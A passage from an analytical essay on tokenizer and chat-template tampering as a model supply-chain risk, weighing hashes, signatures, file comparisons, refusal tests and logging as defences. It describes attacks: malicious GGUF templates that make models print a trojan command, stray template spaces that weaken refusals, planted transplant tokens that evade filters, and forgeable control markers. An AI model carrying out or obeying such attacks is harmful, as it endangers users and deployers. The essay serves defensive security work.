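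None of these reports measures refusals. The test would have been easy because a faulty file and its replacement could contain the same weights, so any difference in refusals would come from the tokenizer. Geh and colleagues' work suggests that refusals could weaken on text that the faulty file split in unusual ways, but the file may have tokenized most short, common words normally.

### Training on tokens the model did not write

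The previous section described retokenization as a defense. In reinforcement learning, the same operation can cause a fault.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. The model generates a reply v, a program scores it, and the trainer makes the reply's tokens more likely if the score was better than average and less likely if it was worse. If A is the reply's score relative to the average, a simple form of the update moves the weights in the direction

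A · ∇ Σ_t log p_θ(v_t | v_1, …, v_{t−1})

The trainer needs the exact tokens the model generated. Agent software often passes only text, because it has to read the reply and run any tools the model called. If the trainer encodes that text again, it uses v′ = f(g(v)) in place of the original tokens v, and v′ may contain tokens the model never generated.

In October 2025, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gave the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", after which the tokenizer encodes the same text as "HAV" and "ING". It also described two related faults that can change the text itself. Software may reformat a tool call or correct the model's errors in it, so that training never penalizes them. The programs that generate replies and the programs that train on them may use different chat templates.

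According to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent software labels terminal output as a user message, so the template deletes earlier reasoning in the middle of a long task.

People noticed these faults because training became unstable. *AT²PO* (2026) reports that several runs replicating an earlier training method on Qwen3 models collapsed early, and that training stabilized once the runs kept the original token identifiers. When He and Xie trained a Qwen3-8B agent to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, training without the original tokens collapsed before step 50. *Agentic RL* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, with occasional jumps in the loss and eventually a crash.

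However, differences in how the same text is encoded may be too rare to explain these collapses. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) sampled 2,048 replies from each of four models in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. At most 5.2% of replies and 0.08% of tokens changed. Excluding the smallest model's answers to school mathematics problems, fewer than 0.4% of replies changed.

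They also split tokens deliberately to test how sensitive training is to splitting. Splitting about one token in 25 changed a single update 0.556 times as much as switching to a different batch of replies did. In full training runs, they split a tenth of the tokens, which is more than a hundred times the highest natural rate. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

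These results may differ because the unstable runs involved tools and several turns, whereas Dong and Qin's replies did not. Dong and Qin also constructed cases of the two related faults. Re-applying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. Keeping the original tokens prevents all of these changes, so the collapses are good evidence for keeping the tokens but weak evidence that different splits of identical text caused the problem.

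The usual fix is to save the token identifiers as the model generates them. vLLM has been able to return them since version 0.10.2, and *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, calls this practice "critical" for the form of reinforcement learning its developers used. *Agentic RL* states the rule that software should never re-encode tokens it has decoded. This also requires a template that keeps earlier text unchanged when the software adds a tool result. Of 19 model families tested, 18 met this requirement, and Qwen3 needed a one-line change.

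Some fixes introduce a new mismatch. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that two training systems put the original tokens back into the conversation before training. But if the model had already read the re-encoded version when it wrote its next reply, the trainer evaluates that reply as if it followed a prompt the model never saw. *Agent Lightning v1.0* instead joins two turns only when their tokens match exactly, and otherwise trains on them separately.

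These studies measured stability, accuracy or reward, but not refusals. Developers can also use reinforcement learning for safety training, so the same fault could in principle weaken what a model learns about refusing. A model whose training collapsed would probably never reach users, so a small error that leaves training looking normal is the greater concern.

### When an accident looks like an attack

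A mistake and an act of sabotage can leave identical files, so a check that finds the trailing space in Vicuna's template would do so whether someone added it by accident or on purpose. The cause still matters, because correcting the file fixes a mistake but doesn't remove a saboteur's access.

The difference is that an attacker can design an edit to pass a known check. How each check works suggests what it would catch:

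| Check | Accident it can find | Deliberate edit it can find | Deliberate edit it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the template with the developer's copy | A trailing space | Hidden instructions | An edit to the developer's own copy |
| Decode and re-encode each vocabulary entry | Unreachable tokens | A remapping that leaves an identifier without text | A full swap of two words |
| Encode a fixed text and compare identifiers | The wrong pre-tokenizer | A remapped word in that text | A remapped word that the text doesn't contain |
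| Compare a training conversation's tokens with a fresh rendering | Lost reasoning | A changed control token | Altered merge rules that leave the text intact |

The last check, which LMSYS built for its training software, compares the control tokens and then the decoded text between them. By design, it ignores differences in how the same text is split into tokens. That is sensible for finding bugs, but a security check would need to report those differences too, since the split alone can affect refusals.

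Tests of output quality are a poor substitute for either kind of check. The extra space in Mistral-7B's template raised its rate of harmful replies from 21% to 58%, but Lin and colleagues found that the same space only slightly lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems.

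## Whether tokenizer audits belong in model supply-chain security

A tokenizer audit is a set of checks on the files that turn text into identifiers and back, including the chat template. The case for making it a routine part of model supply-chain security (checking the people, files and tools through which a model reaches its user) runs roughly as follows:

1. Editing tokenizer files can change what a deployed model does.
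2. The scanners and reviews that people already use miss such edits.
3. Checks that exist today would catch them.
4. Those checks cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.

The evidence for the first premise is strong when it concerns actions and weaker when it concerns refusals. Divyanshu's edits made agents run commands and tool calls that the network had not produced. One stray space in a chat template made Vicuna-7B answer harmful requests that it normally refused. But nobody has published refusal rates before and after a remapping, so an auditor concerned mainly with refusals has more reason to examine the template than the vocabulary.

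### Malicious tokenizer files in real use

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe a malicious vocabulary, merge rule or normalizer found in real use. However, a malicious chat template has been found, and chat templates are usually distributed with the tokenizer's files.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, at the end of a GGUF file. The attacker later changed the chat template to make the model print the command that unpacks the trojan. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker's account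 offered its two models as "uncensored", and that a copy of one of the five malicious models was still available on Ollama, a service for running models locally, after Hugging Face disabled the originals.

In this case, the template was meant to put a command in front of a user or a coding agent, not to weaken refusals, and an "uncensored" model would have had few refusals to weaken. The download count also overstates the harm, because the trojan needs a Windows machine and presumably a person or agent willing to run what the model prints.

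Anyone who read the template when the model first appeared would have found nothing wrong with it, so a single review at adoption isn't enough if the software later fetches a newer version.

Earlier in the year, this kind of attack still looked hypothetical. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's study for Splunk, a data analysis company, examined the chat templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and found no malicious templates. The scan read only the template fields, so it provides no evidence about vocabularies. An altered vocabulary would also be harder to spot than a malicious template, which contains readable instructions, because two swapped words would look like ordinary lines in a table of 100,000 or more. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried this kind of attack.

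Still, the attackers who have been caught mostly used ordinary malicious code. The repository that HiddenLayer reported in May 2026 relied on a script. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that the security company JFrog found in November. The agent was publishing fake models whose configuration file pointed the loading software at password-stealing code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on November 24, two days before Düzgün's scan, so the scan's count of five malicious models could include only those still online at the time.

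### What scanners look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file in a repository, including any tokenizer files, each time someone changes the repository. But malware scanners look for malicious programs, so they are not designed to detect a vocabulary with two words swapped.

The hub's commercial scanners have a similar focus. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog describes scanning model files for malicious code, and its Protect AI page lists exploits in pickle and Keras, two file formats that can run code when loaded. A rule in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* comes closer to the tokenizer because it covers malicious code in a GGUF file's chat template. It suggests rendering the template in a sandbox, which isolates harmful code from the rest of the machine.

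A template can also do harm without escaping a sandbox. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, explains that poisoned templates pass the hub's scans because they are valid Jinja and use the template language as its designers intended. A sandbox would render such a template normally and include the attacker's instruction in the output.

The second premise holds up well for vocabularies and partly for templates. Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer told Culafi, a reporter for the security news site Dark Reading, that no free public scanner covered tokenizer tampering. Düzgün has since described GGUF Radar, a tool that looks for malicious GGUF files and rebuilds clean ones, so the gap has probably narrowed for templates.

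General catalogs of attacks are too broad to prompt a tokenizer audit. ThreatRoundup files the JFrog case under the supply-chain entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used list of attack techniques. That entry would also cover a tampered tokenizer, but it gives an auditor no reason to open the tokenizer file in particular.

### What a signature proves

The most developed standard is a format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the format treats tokenizers, weights, configuration files and datasets as a single unit.

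Model signing relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. Verification fails if someone has altered even one vocabulary entry since the signing.

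A hash is enough to detect a change to a file if the recipient gets the correct hash from a trusted source. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can avoid detection. A signature prevents this unless the attacker also has access to the publisher's key or account.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they have not changed since, but not that they were safe when the publisher signed them. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed a backdoored update that carried a valid certificate. The backdoor went unnoticed for months, partly because people trusted the signature.

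Anyone can publish on an open model hub, so a saboteur can download a model, edit the tokenizer, upload the result under a new publisher name and sign it as that publisher. On Kaggle, another model hub, the upload software creates the signature automatically, according to the project's leader, Mihai Maruseac, on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Verification would succeed for the saboteur's copy too, so the recipient has to know which identity to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of IBM's Granite models to specify the company's signing address when they run the check.

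Signing helps after an attack. Google (2025) recommends a signing method that records each signature in a public log, so investigators can later find out who signed a malicious file. The log also stops a publisher from secretly giving one customer a different model from everyone else's.

Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA signs every model that it hosts in its own catalog, and IBM signs Granite. When Maruseac spoke in July 2026, he still only hoped for checks inside the software that loads models, such as PyTorch, and he named Ollama as a tool that needs them. He expects AI bills of materials, which list the components that went into a model, to come later and be generated from signed records. These would help with tokenizers only if they listed the tokenizer as a component with its own origin, because developers often take it from another project.

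Signing protects less when people run converted copies of models, as many do. Converting a model to GGUF rewrites its files, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The next version of the standard is meant to hold further signed claims, such as a claim that one model is a compressed copy of another. Until then, whoever made the copy can sign it, but the user has no signed link back to the developer.

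### Comparing a tokenizer with the original

If a copy has no useful signature, the obvious check is to compare its tokenizer with the developer's own. This reveals remapped, added and removed tokens, edited merge rules and normalizers, and altered templates. It also works on converted files if the auditor compares the contents (which identifier goes with which text) rather than the raw bytes.

Hodgkinson used a version of this for templates, comparing the one shown on the repository's page with the one inside the GGUF file. Most of the differences were stylistic or adapted a model to different software. An auditor should therefore expect harmless mismatches and read each one before reporting a problem.

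Comparing a tokenizer with the developer's original won't reveal flaws they share, such as under-trained tokens, markers that users can forge, or a configuration error. The comparison also requires an original, which may not exist for a model assembled from several others.

Checking the order of the vocabulary is a partial substitute. In GPT-2's tokenizer and many later ones, identifiers follow the order in which the algorithm learned the merges, so two swapped words would each be out of sequence. This check is an inference from how byte-pair encoding works, and no published trial has tested it. It would miss edits to single-byte tokens, which no merge created, and to tokens added by hand.

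### Tests that run the tokenizer

A round trip finds unknown characters, damaged spacing and some careless remappings, but not a full swap of two words.

Tokens per character is a cruder measure. An operator who records the normal figure for each language would notice at once if it doubled, as it did for English when Verma and Zhang changed how five tokenizers merge text. The measure is good at finding widespread damage to merge rules, but it is nearly useless against a targeted edit such as remapping a word from one token to another, which leaves the count unchanged.

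A scan for under-trained tokens, such as Land and Bartolo's, finds faults that no comparison of files can reveal, because they come from training. The scan isn't a test for tampering, though, since a remapped word still points to a well-trained embedding row.

Tests of control markers need to be thorough. Yang and colleagues put each marker into a user's message alone, inside a sentence, repeated, surrounded by line breaks and in altered Unicode forms. They tested both functions that software might use to encode the message, with and without the usual protective setting. A test that tried only one function, or only the markers labeled special, could have passed many tokenizers that fail in practice. Their audit left out models whose tokenizer needs its own code to load, and those deserve extra suspicion because loading them means running third-party code.

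*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) provides an example of a developer's routine audit. It presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, modified from one of OpenAI's, and reports that the tokenizer passed all 23 tests in an internal suite. The tests cover vocabulary integrity, special tokens, sequence lengths, languages, edge cases and adversarial input. One test flagged 46 odd tokens, including 20 with broken characters and 18 with invisible or direction-changing characters. The developers kept all 46 because they occur in real text and removing them might break merges that other tokens depend on.

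A pass in this suite evidently means that nothing exceeded the developers' own limits. The test for forged control tokens placed invisible characters near the template's boundaries. It did not check whether a user can simply type the marker, a check that every tokenizer audited by Yang and colleagues failed. A buyer who sees "23 of 23" should ask what the tests covered. A remapped tokenizer could also do well on most hygiene tests of this kind, because it is just as well-formed as the original.

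### Checks after a tokenizer transplant

Inspecting a model's files is not a reliable way to find a token that becomes harmful only after a transplant. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* describes filters that failed to detect such tokens. One of them measured how much of a token's vector lies outside the main directions of the donor's embedding space, and the planted tokens fell in the middle of the normal range. Land and Bartolo's scan also missed them in all 20 pairs of small models.

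Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that judge each token by a single number. Suppose the attacker can give planted tokens any value in the range that covers all but a share ε of ordinary tokens. A filter that misses at most a share m of the planted tokens must then reject at least this share of the ordinary vocabulary:

false alarms ≥ 1 − m − ε

With ε = 0.05, a filter that catches 90% of planted tokens would also reject at least 85% of ordinary ones. The proof assumes the attacker knows which number the filter uses and has enough freedom to match it. Combining several measurements makes the attacker's task harder but doesn't remove the problem in principle.

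Counting vocabulary entries is not a reliable check either. The experiments added a new entry, which a count could detect, but an attacker could instead take over one of the reserved slots that many tokenizers already have, leaving the vocabulary size unchanged. If the donor is presented as a copy of a well-known model, comparing its embeddings with the original's should still expose the altered row, but this requires examining the weights as well as the tokenizer.

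So Liu and colleagues recommend that the recipient test the combined model's behavior. The auditor runs the same varied prompts before and after the transplant, counts how often each token appears in the replies, and ranks the tokens by the change:

Δ(t) = rate after(t) − rate before(t)

A harmless transplant should slightly change how often many related tokens appear, while a planted token should appear much more often without similar changes in related tokens, even where it makes no sense. Useful new tokens will also appear more often because their earlier rate is zero, so someone has to judge whether each new token fits its context.

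They also suggest giving the model an almost empty prompt, to which a healthy model should respond with common words and not a rare token. Another test varies the topic and the randomness of the output, since a planted token tends to stay likely whatever the subject. General tests of ability and fluency can show broader damage, which is worth catching even if it is unintended. If a token dominates unrelated replies, they advise quarantining the combined model, discarding the donor's files and starting again from a trusted source.

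There is a version for individual tokens that comes with a guarantee. The auditor picks a threshold q and measures how often a new token's probability exceeds it across many positions in sample text. If the token passes only when this happens at fewer than a share δ of positions, the chance that it appears in a reply of T tokens is at most

1 − (1 − q)^T + δT

For a 200-token reply, the bound is about 4% when q and δ are both 0.0001, but 38% when both are 0.001, which is too high to give much assurance. The strict version is still practical to test. Finding no violations in about 30,000 independent positions would support δ = 0.0001 with 95% confidence, and a model can score every position of a text in one pass.

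The guarantee assumes that the sample text resembles the text the model will process in use. A token that appeared only in replies about one company could go undetected if the sample never mentioned that company. Even a simple count would probably be enough to detect the tokens Liu and colleagues built, because an attack succeeded only if the token appeared in many replies.

### Testing refusals, loading and logging

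A full-pipeline refusal test sends harmful requests to the deployed service as text and checks the decoded output. It can reveal a fault in someone else's copy of the tokenizer or template, which safety scores measured with the developer's own copies cannot. The most informative design runs the same requests and weights with both the deployed files and the developer's originals, because any consistent difference must then come from the files. If the model returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", the auditor should read it at the same point in the pipeline as the program that receives it.

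Sample size limits what such a test can find. If a model refuses all 100 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A hundred requests are enough to reveal a fault like the stray space in Vicuna's template, but they won't reveal a remapped word that none of them contains, so the test is far better at detecting general damage than a backdoor.

Checks at load time address changes made after the download. NVIDIA points out that an attacker can alter the cached copy of a tokenizer or redirect the software to a different cache, so verifying the files in storage isn't enough. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to Holmes, the tool stops a model from starting if verification fails. An attacker who controls the machine could presumably disable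 the check, but would have little need to tamper with the tokenizer.

Logs may be the only way to reconstruct what happened, though they can't prevent it. Zhan and colleagues note that a forged marker produces the same string in the request, the served text and the audit log whether the model received a control token or ordinary tokens. Only the token identifiers differ. Recording them takes little storage, since a four-byte integer is about the same size as the three characters of English that a typical token covers. The log also needs the hash of the tokenizer in use, or investigators may later decode the identifiers with the wrong table. Because identifiers are easy to decode into text, they need the same privacy protection as the messages.

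The table shows which problems each check can find:

| Check | Remapped tokens | Added tokens | Removed tokens | Control tokens and templates | Under-trained tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash or signature | Edits after signing | Edits after signing | Edits after signing | Template edits after signing | No |
| Comparison with the developer's files | Yes | Yes, but not a reused slot with the same name | Yes | Edited templates, not forgeable markers | No |
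| Round trip | Careless edits, not a full swap | Rarely | Only if text becomes unknown | No | No |
| Tokens per character | No | Only in large numbers | Only in large numbers | No | No |
| Scan for under-trained tokens | No | Untrained rows, but not the planted transplant token | No | No | Yes |
| Test of control markers | No | No | A missing marker | Forgeable markers | No |
| Token counts before and after a transplant | No | Yes, if the token appears often | No | No | No |
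| Refusal test through the full pipeline | Only words in the test | If replies change | If refusals change | Faults that affect most replies | Only tokens in the test |
| Signature check at load time | Also edits after download | Also edits after download | Also edits after download | Also template edits after download | No |
| Logs of identifiers | After the event | After the event | After the event | After the event | After the event |

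The third premise is therefore true only of the checks together. Comparing files, for example, catches nearly all tampering with a known original but misses every weakness the original already had.

### What the checks cost

Hashing a tokenizer takes less than a second. Hodgkinson's scan of about 156,000 models downloaded only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file and took about ten seconds per repository, or some 18 days of machine time in total. Because so many models share a template, only roughly 50 templates were worth human review. A GGUF file keeps its vocabulary in the same metadata as its template, so a scan like this could also compare vocabularies with little extra work.

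Refusal tests and transplant checks take more effort because someone has to run the model and interpret the results. False alarms also take time to investigate. Hugging Face's library has moved settings between files over the years, so a comparison of raw files can flag changes that have no effect.

The size of the risk is much harder to pin down. A check is worth its cost c if

c < p · d · L

where p is the chance that a model's files are malicious, d is the chance that the check notices, and L is the loss if it doesn't. Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan as 226,310, so five malicious ones is about one in 45,000. With a made-up loss of $1 million and a check that works 90% of the time, the right-hand side is about $20. That would pay for an automated comparison many times over, but not for an hour of an engineer's time on every model.

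The true value of p could be much higher or lower. Companies don't pick repositories at random, and a model taken directly from a known developer should be much safer than average. But the scan counted only what it could recognize and what was still online that day. It also found no case that relied on an altered vocabulary, so this figure is better evidence about GGUF files in general than about tokenizers. The fourth premise is convincing for the automatic checks but uncertain for the rest, where it depends on what the model can do. An agent with access to payments or customer records has a much larger L than a program that suggests recipes.

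### The case against separate audits

Holmes accepts that tokenizer tampering is dangerous but thinks a solution already exists. Software developers have learned to sign what they publish and verify it before use, and in his view the same practice now needs to be adopted for models. He says building signature checks into deployment is the only control that stops this kind of attack at its source.

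He is largely right about tampering between the developer and the user. A signature over the whole package protects the tokenizer, the template and the weights, and a separate tokenizer check would find little that the signature missed. There is little reason to build a special program for one file that the standard already includes. Schulz told Culafi that checksums and signatures work on the condition that somebody has already shown the model to be safe, as with one that a company like Microsoft has released and signed.

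Signing doesn't help when the signer is the attacker or when the developer made the mistake. The altered donor in a tokenizer transplant could carry a valid signature, and so could every tokenizer in Yang and colleagues' audit that turned typed markers into control tokens. Catching these problems requires testing behavior, and it doesn't much matter whether an organization calls those tests a tokenizer audit or part of its ordinary safety testing.

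Another objection is that anyone who wants a less safe open model has easier options than tampering with a tokenizer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. But the people who download these models mostly know what they are getting, whereas tampering harms people who believe they have the original. The objection is therefore stronger against audits meant to keep unsafe models out of circulation than against audits that protect a company's own deployment.

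Malicious code has worked well enough for attackers who want passwords or control of a computer, so an organization that still loads models with untrusted code should fix that first. But as scanners get better at finding malicious code, attackers have more reason to try files that scanners treat as harmless data. The November campaign may be an early sign of this, although it still relied on an ordinary trojan.

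Several of the warnings also come from companies that sell related products or services. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, which Pearcy's article about signing also promotes, and Holmes's consultancy offers supply-chain security services. Their commercial interest is a reason to discount the urgency of their warnings more than their technical results, which anyone with an open model can reproduce. But HiddenLayer also helped write the signing standard, which is free to use, and Splunk published a scan that found nothing, so the companies' work doesn't always favor their commercial interest.

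Given these objections, the case for tokenizer audits is fairly modest. A company that gets a signed model directly from its developer can rely on the signature, provided it verifies the signature when the model loads, and can add tests of control markers if the model will read text from outsiders. A company that uses a converted or republished copy should also compare the vocabulary and template with the developer's. The more laborious checks make sense for people who transplant tokenizers or change vocabularies themselves, because their final model has no original to compare it with.
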